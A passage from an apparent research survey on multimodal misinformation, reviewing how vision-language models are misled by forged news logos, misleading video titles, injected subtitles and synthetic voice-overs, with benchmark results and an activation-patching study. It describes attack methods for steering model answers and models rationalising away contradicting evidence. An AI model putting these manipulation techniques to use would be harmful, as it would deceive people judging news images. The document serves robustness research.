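If the image-only detector and the detector with both inputs are right but the text-only detector is wrong, the image gets ½ (1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½ (0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post counts as biased towards the image.

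Subtracting one line from the other leaves *V*(image) − *V*(text), so the classification does not depend on the verdict of the detector with both inputs. A post also counts as balanced if the image-only and text-only detectors both get it right, even though either input alone would have been enough.

The second measure traces how strongly image and text tokens influence a vision-language model's answer through attention. The third estimates the effect of the main and irrelevant parts of each input by comparing the detectors' outputs with and without them.

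Three people classified 300 posts from Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts, and 300 from MMFakeBench. They judged 75% of the Fakeddit posts and 74% of the MMFakeBench posts balanced. The vote matched their classifications on 79.3% of the Fakeddit posts and 83.3% of the MMFakeBench posts, only a modest improvement on calling every post balanced. None of the three measures was better than that baseline by itself. Changing one of the underlying detectors lowered the vote's accuracy to as little as 68.3% on Fakeddit and 60.0% on MMFakeBench, so a post's classification depends partly on which detectors the researchers chose.

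The last row of the table on wording also comes from Fakeddit, and it shows 90.9% accuracy from text alone. A person may need both the picture and the caption to judge a post that a detector can label from its style, so keeping only the posts that people consider balanced would not necessarily remove the shortcut.

### When someone rewrites only the caption

Someone who posts a genuine photograph with a false caption can exploit a detector's reliance on text by rewording the caption to sound like the true ones in the training data. If the detector relies on the image instead, the photograph may pass with any caption.

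VERITE's miscaptioned pairs come closest to this situation. The detector with the best overall score recognised only 33.4% of them as miscaptioned, and several others recognised fewer than 20%. The top-scoring detector may have labelled some of the pairs it missed as having the wrong image, which would still have been a warning.

Few experiments have changed only the text given to a trained detector. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) tested five older detectors and found that changing only the text lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, while changing only the image lowered it far more. This seems to be limited evidence against the idea that captions are the easier target, because the text changes replaced characters or words without giving the caption a new style, and the image changes required knowledge of the model's internals. Resizing the altered images also restored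 much of the lost accuracy.

Changing the style of a whole text can do more harm, at least to language models that judge news without pictures or special training. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), the most damaging set of rewrites pushed accuracy significantly below chance for every model and dataset in the main results. A detector that also receives the picture might be more robust, but the results on COSMOS give little reason to expect that.

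Training on rewritten captions may help. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a detector trained on each video's original caption and on neutral, formal and sensational rewrites. The detector did worse on both of the paper's datasets without the rewrites. In the examples shown, rewriting a caption also changed its match with the video more for false items than for true ones.

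*VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025) describes tests with captions that contradict their pictures, such as a caption calling a protest a peaceful gathering. A false caption that fits its footage, like the one on the Glasgow video, would be a harder test.

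## News logos and on-screen branding

A trained detector can do well on Weibo by recognising the formal style of the news agency Xinhua, an indirect clue to who wrote a post. A logo is a much more direct clue. It is a source cue, meaning a sign of who published something, such as an outlet's name, logo or web domain. A source cue can affect whether a person or a model treats the picture as credible, even though, unlike a caption, it makes no claim about what the picture shows.

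### What a logo can and cannot establish

Someone who sees a familiar logo on a video may accept three different propositions at once:

- The outlet is reliable.
- The outlet published this item.
- The item is true.

A forger exploits the step from the first to the second. The BBC may be very reliable, but anyone can copy its logo.

Suppose an outlet really published a share *g* of the items that carry its logo. If a share *r* of its own items and a share *f* of the forgeries are true, the chance that an item with the logo is true is

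*g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

Knowing how reliable an outlet is doesn't help much when its logo may be forged. For example, an outlet might be right 98% of the time, and forgeries 5% of the time. If the outlet published 99% of the items carrying its logo, 97% of those items are true. If it published only half, 51.5% are true, and even if the outlet were always right, that would rise by just one percentage point.

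Forgeries can also contain true claims. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) examines screenshots that a parody account posted on X, often with a request for Grok to judge the story. One headline was about a man who "rewrote Australia's rules" on abortion and marijuana. The photograph came from a 2022 Sydney Morning Herald article about Moss Cass, a former minister who, according to its headline, helped change Australia. But the New York Post never ran the headline in the screenshot. Lead Stories searched the Post's website for Cass's name and for words from the headline, then searched Google for the full headline on that site, and found nothing relevant.

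Some of the account's captions contradicted the forged headlines, as if to expose false reporting by the Post. If a chatbot replied only that such a story was false, readers could conclude that the Post had published it. A useful answer has to address who published the story as well as whether it is true.

### Campaigns that forge news branding

NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, counted at least 906 fake reports that Russian influence operations published under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026 (summarised in Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands*, 2026). The operators copied logos and on-screen graphics, and sometimes cloned a reporter's voice. They used Euronews's name most often, 82 times. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850% increase over the last year. Observador's *Aumentam reportagens falsas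 nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026) reports 85 fakes related to the French presidential election.

A fake news report may use genuine footage. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes 16 videos in which American celebrities seem to tell people not to vote for Democrats. A Russian network took real footage of the celebrities, manipulated the sound and added CNN's logo. A verifier that looked only at still frames could correctly conclude that a camera had recorded the celebrities and still miss the forgery.

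Forgers also copy news websites. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes web domains that closely imitate established Western outlets. Other operators invent outlets. *Local French media outlets imitated as part of Russian propaganda strategy* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) links sham French local news sites to a known propagandist. An invented outlet has no established reputation, so it has to rely on a plausible name and a familiar layout.

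### The same article under eight mastheads

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured how much a news outlet's identity affects a model's rating of its credibility. They wrote six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a telescope and a railway, and made screenshots of each under the mastheads of eight outlets. One set of screenshots showed the outlet's name in plain styling, and another showed its real logo with the name hidden. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and recorded the log-odds of "yes" over "no".

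The last column gives ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Lower is better.

| Outlet | Log-odds with name | Log-odds with logo | Professional rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 | 6.0 |
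| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

The names produced a range of 10.91. With the same six articles, the probability of "yes" rather than "no" was 99.8% for The New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer.

Logos shown without the outlets' names still shifted scores, over a range of 7.08. The BBC's logo scored higher than its name, while the National Enquirer's name lowered scores far more than its logo did. Removing all readable text from a screenshot could therefore leave much of the effect in place.

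The model's order of the eight outlets closely matched the professional one, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical orders). The only differences are that The New York Times and Reuters swap places, as do the Daily Mail and The Sun. With so few outlets, the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.26 to 1).

Liao and Cao gave the four reputable outlets a broadsheet layout and the others a tabloid layout, so the masthead may not have been the only difference between the screenshots. The layout difference probably matters little, because without a masthead the two layouts differed by about 1 in log-odds, while the four tabloid-style outlets spanned a range of about 6.

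Real home pages from seven of the outlets gave a similar range of 9.25. The results changed more when Liao and Cao asked about trust instead of credibility. The range shrank to 3.30, and the order only loosely matched the original. The 10.91 figure therefore applies only to one question asked of one model.

### Good branding on poor sourcing

Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One attributed its claims to named people and public records, and the other used sensational wording and phrases such as "sources say". The table shows the average log-odds that the source was credible.

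| Masthead | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Less reputable outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The chance of "yes" was about 83% for a poorly sourced article with a reputable masthead, but 27% for a well-sourced article with a less reputable one. On average, changing the masthead moved the log-odds by 5.83, which is 1.79 times the 3.25 from changing the sourcing.

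The model could tell the two versions apart. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answers depended almost entirely on the text, not the masthead. They conclude that the model gives more weight to the outlet than to evidence it can read.

That conclusion is a little harsh, given the question. An outlet's record is better evidence of its credibility than a single article, so a reader who found a badly sourced story in The New York Times could reasonably still call the paper credible. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a fairer test of misplaced trust.

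Liao and Cao built a benchmark called CueTrust to compare source cues. It divides the effect of a cue by the effect of the sourcing, so a value above 1 means the cue mattered more than the sourcing. They tested seven open models, keeping the outlet fixed whenever they changed something other than its identity.

| Cue | What they compared | Range across models | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masthead | The four reputable outlets and the four others | 0.44 to 3.44 | 5 |
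| Web domain | nytimes.com and infowars.com in an address bar | 0.06 to 3.13 | 4 |
| Layout | A broadsheet page and a social-media page | 0.21 to 1.12 | 1 |
| Author | Bob Woodward and "a contributor" | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Expert in the text | A named expert and an anonymous source | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0 |

Only the outlet's identity regularly outweighed the sourcing. Layout did so (a value above 1) only in the smallest InternVL model, and that result was not statistically significant. Larger models were not safer. In the InternVL family, the value for web domains rose from 0.24 to 1.33 and then 3.13 as the models grew.

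These values also depend on the examples. In a separate test, Infowars scored −11.1 with the main model, far below any of the tabloids, so the domain comparison was unusually stark. The byline "A contributor" is only anonymous, and a notorious fabricator's byline might have had a much larger effect than the one in the table.

### Where in the network the judgment forms

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers. To find out where the outlet begins to affect the answer, Liao and Cao ran the model on a National Enquirer page and on the same page with the Daily Mail's name. They then repeated the Enquirer run, but at one layer replaced the vector at the last position, where the answer begins, with the vector from the Daily Mail run. This technique is called activation patching. They scored each replacement as

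(patched − Enquirer) / (Daily Mail − Enquirer)

where each term is the log-odds of "yes". A score of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that the answer became the one for the Daily Mail.

The score was 0.05 at layer 18, 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21, and it reached 1 in the last layer. InternVL3-8B, from a different family, showed a similar rise at about the same relative depth. Liao and Cao conclude that the credibility judgment forms in layers 19 to 21. Since they replaced only the vector at the last position, the experiment shows in which layers the judgment reaches that position, where the model answers. The model may well recognise the outlet in earlier layers, at the positions that represent the masthead.

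They ran the same test on sourcing by copying vectors between well-sourced and poorly sourced articles under one masthead. Replacing the vectors in those layers transferred 75% of the effect, compared with 76% for mastheads. This suggests that the model combines both kinds of evidence into one judgment, much as in Barua and colleagues' weighted sum, rather than processing the masthead separately. The masthead usually determines the answer because its contribution is larger.

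Liao and Cao also weakened the effect by changing the model's internal vectors. They found a direction at layer 20 associated with low credibility, and shifting the reputable outlets' vectors along it cut the gap between mastheads by 41%. Instructing the model in the prompt to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet had a larger effect, reducing the ratio from 1.79 to 0.05.

All of this concerns an outlet's credibility. Liao and Cao never asked whether a photograph was authentic or showed what its caption claimed.

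### Generated images in trusted formats

*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fifteen vision-language models and six specialised detectors could tell if AI had generated an image. The test used 600 images containing false claims, made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, with 100 in each of six formats: news layouts, official notices, app and website screens, certificates and receipts, charts, and exam or school documents. It also included 450 real images of the same kinds.

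The table gives percentages for six of the models and the best specialised detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images accepted, so guessing would score 50.

| Judge | All fakes caught | Fake news layouts caught | Real images called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 4.0 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 77 |
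| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 53 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 51 |
| Hive AI (detector) | 75.2 | 81.0 | 0.9 | 87 |

On average, the fifteen models caught 31.2% of all fakes and 27.5% of the fake news layouts. Grok flagged fakes and real images at nearly the same rate. Llama caught the most fakes, but only because it called almost everything fake. Twenty university students judged a sample of 200 images, with five judgments per image. Their majority verdicts caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real images. They did better than most of the models but worse than the two Claude models.

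The models did worst on fakes that looked like photographs of a screen, catching only 18.1%. Researchers made one of these with forged branding to imitate a broadcast by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, and a Qwen model classified it as real with 98% confidence. The model's explanation mentioned CCTV, but the stated reasons were screen glare, sharp text and the wavy patterns that appear when a camera photographs a display.

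When models missed a fake, 66% of their explanations cited a structured layout or template as a sign of authenticity, and 61% cited the conventions of screenshots or interfaces. Yang and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal what caused the verdict. The benchmark also has no copies of the same fakes without the trusted format, so it can't be used to test whether the format misled the models. Another possible explanation is that GPT Image 2 produces text and flat graphics that are hard to tell from real ones.

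In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how convincing AI-generated images of false claims look. They asked commercial image generators to present 1,000 false claims in ten formats each, including newspaper pages, television broadcasts and documentary photographs. GPT Image 2 fully conveyed the false claim in 92.3% of attempts at a newspaper page and 89.8% at a broadcast, but only 23.9% at a documentary photograph. A forger may therefore find it easier to generate a fake news report of an event than a fake photograph of it.

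Seven vision-language models rated the credibility of GPT Image 2's pictures at about 4.1 out of 5 on average. Twenty people each rated 100 images, and their scores differed slightly from the models' but varied between formats in a similar way.

These ratings don't show that the judges were fooled. The models rated whether a typical viewer would find the image convincing, and their instructions included the prompt that had produced it, which revealed that it was generated. The human judges saw only the images, but none of these were genuine newspaper pages or broadcasts, so we can't tell whether a real page would score higher than 4.1.

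No published experiment seems to have put a reputable outlet's logo, a tabloid's logo and an invented one on the same news photographs and asked whether each photograph was genuine. Liao and Cao changed the branding but asked about the source, and Yang and colleagues asked about authenticity without changing the branding. Lee and colleagues found that added logos can flip correct verdicts on authenticity, which suggests that news logos would have some effect. The size of that effect is unknown, as is the effect on questions about place and date.

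### When trust in the outlet is justified

A model is usually right to favour reputable outlets. Liao and Cao write of this preference that "most of it is warranted", and they don't propose removing it. A genuine BBC report that places a fire in Glasgow is much better evidence than an anonymous caption, and a model that always ignored the outlet would lose that evidence.

Forgeries are also rare compared with genuine reports. Euronews published far more than 82 real items in the three and a half years that NewsGuard examined, so *g* is close to 1 across all items that carry its logo. But people are more likely to ask chatbots about a surprising clip that a stranger reposted, and forgeries are probably much more common among such clips. Forgers also choose which logo to copy, and the better a model's preferences match professional ratings, the more easily they can predict which logo will persuade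 it.

How much a news logo proves depends largely on how the item reached the model. If the software fetched a page from the outlet's website, the outlet almost certainly published it. If a user uploaded a screenshot, the logo and even the address bar could be faked, so the model needs other confirmation, such as a search of the outlet's site or a provenance record.

Relying on credible news outlets can also mislead a chatbot when their reports are real. In June 2025, Grok said that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real. DFRLab found that Grok based this on reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, which was factual but did not establish that the video was genuine.

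Distrust of an outlet can also cause errors, by leading a model to reject genuine images. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of fake-news detection, warns that models may associate particular outlets with misinformation even when a claim is accurate. A tabloid can be the first to publish a genuine photograph, and someone could add a tabloid's logo to a photograph to discredit it.

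## Titles, subtitles and narration in video

Most words in a video are present for only part of it, though a broadcaster's logo usually stays in the corner throughout. A creator title is text that an editor adds to describe the footage, such as "Tel Aviv tonight". A subtitle is supposed to transcribe or translate what someone in the video says. Narration is speech about the footage, and it reaches a model as sound or as a transcript.

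A title is false if it misdescribes the footage. A subtitle can misreport the speech, or accurately transcribe a narrator who is lying. Someone checking a subtitled clip therefore has to compare the subtitles with the speech, and then the speech with the footage.

### Which frames the model receives

Most video has at least 24 frames per second, but models usually receive only a small sample of them. Gemini models take one frame per second by default, along with the sound and a timestamp for each second. Google warns developers that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Other set-ups use a fixed number of frames, whatever the video's length. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors in video models, used 16 frames per video.

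If a video lasts *L* seconds and the software takes *k* evenly spaced frames, the gap between frames is *L*/*k*. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, compare this gap with the length *d* of an event. They call the result the coverage ratio:

*ρ* = *d* / (*L*/*k*) = *d* × *k* / *L*

When *ρ* is 1 or more, at least one frame always shows the event. When *ρ* is less than 1, the event can fall between two frames, and if sampling starts at a random point, the chance that a frame shows it is *ρ*. The table gives invented examples for a two-minute clip and 16 frames, spaced 7.5 seconds apart.

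| What appears | Time on screen | *ρ* | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creator title | 30 seconds | 4 | Four frames with the title |
| A street sign that the camera passes | 3 seconds | 0.4 | A 40% chance of one frame with the sign |
| The flash of an explosion | 0.5 seconds | 0.07 | A 7% chance of one frame with the flash |

A model could therefore receive the title four times and never receive the sign that refutes it. Giving the title less weight would not help the model read the sign. At one frame per second, the model would receive the sign three times but would still miss the flash half the time.

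Several newer Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which they request parts of the transcript, frames or sound according to the prompt. This lets them look closely at a brief moment, but they might also answer from the transcript without loading the frames that contradict the transcript. Cao and colleagues warn of a similar problem with tools that select frames based on the user's prompt, since a false claim in the prompt can lead them to select frames that seem to support it.

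### Changing one fact in a title

*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether a false title can override what a video plainly shows. It used 5,063 cases built from 2,811 videos. Each case has a multiple-choice question and three versions of a video: one with no added claim, one with an accurate title and one with a misleading title. The two titles have the same design, position and timing, and differ in only one fact.

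In one video, a man in a green T-shirt uses tongs to move a shellfish onto a grill. The misleading title says a red-haired woman in white did it. She is the trap answer, meaning the wrong option that the title supports.

Zhu and colleagues fixed the question, the right answer and the trap answer before writing the titles. They also reworded or dropped any question that could legitimately be answered from a title. For example, "What is the price?" might refer to a price in the title, so the question has to be about the price on the shelf tag. None of the questions included an instruction to ignore the text.

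Eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy with no claim, 98.5% with the accurate title and 51.9% with the misleading one. To find out where the lost answers went, the researchers calculated a trap-flip rate:

trap-flip rate = (answers that were right with no claim and became the trap answer) / (answers that were right with no claim)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without a title. With misleading titles, 40 of those 90 answers change to the trap answer, one changes to another wrong answer, and 49 stay right. The trap-flip rate is 40/90, or 44%. The rate excludes the other ten questions because the model got them wrong even without a title.

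The real average was 42.8%, and only 0.6% of the initially correct answers changed to some other wrong answer. The table gives percentages for six of the models.

| Model | No claim | Accurate title | Misleading title | Trap-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.9 | 96.8 | 70.9 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5 | 98.0 | 68.1 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.1 | 99.4 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
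| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4 | 99.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.1 | 98.7 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.6 | 97.2 | 38.2 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 90.1 | 98.5 | 51.9 | 42.8 |

Higher accuracy with no claim did not protect a model from flipping. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on that measure but flipped far more often. Model size also made little difference, as the five Qwen3.5 models all had trap-flip rates between 44.3% and 47.7%.

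False titles misled the two Gemini models least, but true titles also helped them less. An accurate title cut the error rate of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 6.9% to 0.6%, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's only from 9.1% to 3.2%. Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models that resist users' suggestions.

Missing frames probably don't explain most of the flips. The models had usually answered correctly from the same footage without a claim, and each title appeared at about the same time as the evidence that settled the question. But each model used its developer's recommended frame sampling, so sampling may account for some of the differences between models.

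### Events are easier to misreport than subjects

Zhu and colleagues sorted the cases into 14 classes by which fact the misleading title changed. The table gives average trap-flip rates for eight of these classes.

| What the title changed | Example | Trap-flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event happened, or its outcome | Succeeds → fails | 72.1 |
| A comparison | Equal amounts → unequal amounts | 64.6 |
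| A cause | Pushed by hand → driven by a motor | 57.5 |
| An action | Walking → running | 46.7 |
| A visible attribute or state | Red clothing → blue clothing | 27.5 |
| Order, time, duration or frequency | Before → after | 26.2 |
| Text in the scene | "Edit Profile" → "View Profile" | 21.0 |
| The subject of the whole video | Making chips → making fries | 7.7 |

With accurate titles, the same answers flipped to the trap answer at most 1.1% of the time in any class, so the false fact caused the flips, not the presence of a title.

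The subject of a whole video is visible in many frames, which gives the model plenty of evidence against a false title, while an event's outcome may be visible for only a moment. This can't be the whole explanation, because questions about order and timing also depend on particular moments but had a fairly low rate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models are more susceptible when a question requires reasoning and not just reading. The whole-video figure is also less certain than most because it comes from only 130 cases.

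By this pattern, a title on war footage would be unlikely to make a model label a burning building as a football match, but it might more easily make it report that a missile hit the building when the clip shows the missile missing.

### How the models justified the trap answer

The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Zhu and colleagues took 600 of these reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, half from answers that had flipped and half from answers that had stayed right. They then had GPT-5.5 classify how each trace used the title, without showing it which group the trace came from.

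Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of the traces that flipped to a wrong answer cited the title as evidence, compared with 4% or 5% of the traces that stayed right. Most of the traces that stayed right mentioned the title but rejected it.

In 138 of the 300 flipped traces, the model acknowledged evidence that conflicted with the title, and in 119 of those (86%) it explained the conflict away. When asked for the alarm time on a phone, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the title gave 07:04 and the screen showed 07:05, but reasoned that an alarm set for 07:04 could still be ringing a minute later. Seed 2.1 Pro had seen a small wheel-like object on a bicycle, but labeled it a pedal after reading a title that said the bicycle had no support wheels.

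The 86% covers only answers that flipped. A model that noticed a conflict and trusted the picture would usually not have flipped, so the figure is not the chance that a model will give in after noticing a conflict.

A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its answer, and for Seed 2.1 Pro the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning.

Some of the flips may come from guesses about how the test was written. Gemini 3.5 Flash read "Sandhill" on a revolving door but chose "Welcome", the word in the title, because it assumed the question was "clearly keyed to the text overlay". A chatbot would have less reason to make such guesses when someone asks it about a clip from a news feed.

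### Text on every frame

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Cui, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes VisualTextTrap, a benchmark of 6,057 samples in which the added text stays on screen for the whole video. The benchmark compares no added text, matching text and contradictory text, but the matching and contradictory texts may differ in more than one fact. The questions cover timing, actions, objects and positions.

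With contradictory text, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60% to 73% of the questions correctly, depending on which of three collections the videos came from. Its score on VisualTrust, 70.9%, is in the same range. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 16% to 35% correctly. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the text must have drawn Qwen3-VL-30B towards a wrong answer on the collection where it scored 16%.

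These scores include questions a model would have got wrong even without the text, so unlike a trap-flip rate, they don't isolate the text's effect.

Cui and colleagues also rated how strongly each text contradicted its video, from a weak association to a direct reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate as the contradiction grew stronger, while the Qwen3-VL and InternVL models became less accurate. A strong model may detect a blatant falsehood more easily than a subtle one. If so, changing a detail would deceive it more often than reversing the meaning.

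### When the user describes the event

Cao and colleagues tested claims from the user rather than from on-screen text. They inserted two short action clips into a longer video and had the user state which action came first. They also made a second version of each video with the actions swapped, so the same statement was true of one version and false of the other. They then shifted the sampling so that the model's 16 frames either caught both actions or missed both.

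When the frames missed the actions, the two versions looked identical to the models. Each of the nine models therefore had to accept true and false statements equally often, at rates that ranged from 59% to 98% across models. Adding timestamps did not help because the timestamped frames showed only the background.

Catching the actions was necessary but rarely enough. Four of the nine models could not work out the order even after catching the actions. Of the five that could, four still accepted between 82% and 95% of the false statements, including Molmo2 (87%), which was best at reading the order without a claim. The fifth, InternVL3, accepted 26% of false statements and 77% of true ones. Its successor, InternVL3.5, accepted 82% of the false ones, so newer models do not necessarily reject more false statements.

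Cao and colleagues conclude that frame sampling and trust in users are separate problems. Training a model to doubt its users can't recover an event that is missing from the sampled frames. The videos were artificial and the test covered only the order of events, but the same reasoning applies when the sampled frames include a title and omit a brief event.

### False subtitles and true transcripts

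In INFACT, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with two kinds of altered subtitles. Injected subtitles were new lines drawn over parts of the video. About one in five was misleading, such as a line about closing a door while someone opens it, and the rest were irrelevant. Garbled subtitles transcribed the real speech, but with spelling errors and up to two seconds early or late.

On questions answerable from the video itself, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91% of its right answers when subtitles were injected and GPT-5.1 kept 82%, but the twelve open models kept only 56% to 72%. With garbled subtitles, all 14 models kept 89% to 98%. Models apparently cope much better with bad transcription than with subtitles about something else.

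People could still answer most questions with either alteration. Three annotators watched samples of the altered videos and chose answers by majority vote. Even with misleading subtitles, they judged 94% of the questions answerable and agreed with the original answer on 94.5% of those.

The published scores combine misleading and irrelevant lines, so they don't isolate the harm done by the misleading ones. The misleading lines described the action on screen, as a creator's title would, and did not misreport what anyone said. A mistranslated speech would be a different test, and a model that received only the frames could not detect the error.

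Giving models more frames did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of frames from 8 to 32 on 500 videos, the models' resistance to corrupted evidence, which included both kinds of subtitles, changed only modestly.

Even an accurate transcript can mislead a model. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tests whether models can judge a speaker's sentiment when the words suggest the wrong one. Three vision-language models judged 61% to 69% of such clips correctly from muted video, but they often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when they also received the transcript. Checking the transcript against the audio would not fix this error, because a person who says "wonderful" with a grimace is still transcribed correctly.

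### Speech added to unchanged video

Someone can make a video misleading by changing only its sound. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) measured how this affects models that process both audio and video. They mixed a synthetic voice repeating a wrong answer into the videos' soundtracks.

On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine sound and vision, the voice said "The answer is" and then read out a wrong option. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave that option in 43.4% of its answers, up from 9.5%, and its accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%. Qwen3-Omni-30B gave it in 61.4%, up from 14.4%.

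The strong Gemini models lost little accuracy on simple visual questions. On MMA-Bench, which asks models to identify what a video shows, the voice named a wrong object. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.5%, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 76.7% to 63.8%. A clearly visible object is strong evidence against the voice, whereas many WorldSense questions were hard even without the voice. The wording also differed between the two benchmarks, so question difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

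Chen and Ghadiyaram also presented the same wrong WorldSense answers as text in the prompt and as text on the screen. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the wrong option.

| Model | Nothing added | Speech | On-screen text | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6 | 48.3 | 49.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 53.8 |
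| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 32.2 | 41.0 | 46.6 |

On-screen text misled all four models more often than speech did, on both WorldSense and MMA-Bench. The two can also reinforce each other, for example when a narrator reads a title aloud. On MMA-Bench's visual questions, speech alone led Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to the wrong object 24% of the time, on-screen text alone 50%, and both together 83%. Adding speech to the text made no difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same questions.

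The spoken words mattered far more than the extra sound. With random speech added, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the wrong WorldSense option 17% of the time, about as often as with no added speech. This rose to 64% when the voice read out the wrong option, and to 82% when it spoke a short phrase that GPT-4o mini had written to suit the question.

The speech could mislead the model even when people rarely understood all of it. With the synthetic voice turned down to a quarter of its original volume, 16 listeners noticed it in 70% of their ratings but understood every word in only 4%. At that volume, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still chose the wrong option 32% of the time, compared with 18% when the voice was muted.

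These voices differed a lot from real narration. Someone who dubs a news clip doesn't know what question a viewer will ask, and wouldn't repeat "The answer is" throughout. Some models may have taken the repeated sentence as an instruction, so natural narration could have a smaller effect. It could also have a larger one if it seems more credible.

Two older results suggest that models differ greatly in how much they use sound. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that mismatched soundtracks made Qwen2.5-Omni-7B clearly less accurate on visual questions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite kept its visual accuracy but could hardly identify the sounds. *VGGSounder* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 classified sounds much better in clips with voice-over narration than in clips without it, perhaps because the narrators often named what was making the sound. A model that has learned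 to rely on narration may be easier to mislead with a false voice-over.

### Authenticity, place and date

Nearly all these experiments use questions about what happens in a clip, which can be answered from the clip itself. They seldom test whether the footage is authentic or where and when it was filmed. INFACT does include questions about which city a video was recorded in, but its subtitle scores combine them with questions about history, repairs and the laws of physics.

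VisualTrust excludes cases in which the video can't refute the misleading title. Footage of a night-time fire often can't refute a false location, like the Tel Aviv caption on the Glasgow video, so a model might follow such a caption more than 42.8% of the time. But it would not be overriding visual evidence by doing so. A fair test of these cases would have to count "the clip doesn't show where this is" as a correct answer.

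One of the few relevant results on authenticity comes from *AV-FABLE* (2026), which tests trained forgery detectors rather than chatbots. When only the speech in genuine videos was replaced, a detector that shared information between sound and vision wrongly flagged the unaltered picture in 11.8% to 15.1% of videos, up from 4.6% with the original sound. In its training data, replaced speech came with edited pictures, so it had learned to associate the two. A detector that processed sound and vision separately wrongly flagged 2.9% with either the original or the replaced speech.

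A video with no words can still mislead. *VisualMontage* (2026) describes attacks that select and rearrange genuine images, including frames from recordings of launches, to get a model to accept a false account of events. The attacks worked without captions and were less successful when posts included them.

Sound can also suggest a place without naming one. Adding Hebrew speech or an air-raid siren to the Glasgow clip could make it seem to be from Tel Aviv without any explicit claim that it is, so a checker looking for false statements in the transcript might find nothing to check.

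## Chatbot verdicts on war and disaster images

Few of the video experiments tested whether a clip was authentic, or where and when it was filmed. Most of the chatbot errors that journalists and fact-checkers have documented involve those questions. Their reports show that chatbots misjudge real news pictures, but they can seldom establish why, because outsiders see the reply and not everything the model received. Reporters also look for mistakes that spread, so these cases don't show how often chatbots are wrong.

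### Four kinds of error

A chatbot can get a picture's context wrong by accepting a false claim about it or rejecting a true one. It can also misjudge authenticity, labeling a genuine picture AI-generated or the reverse. The caption can explain only some of these errors.

| Error | Example | Could the caption have caused it? |
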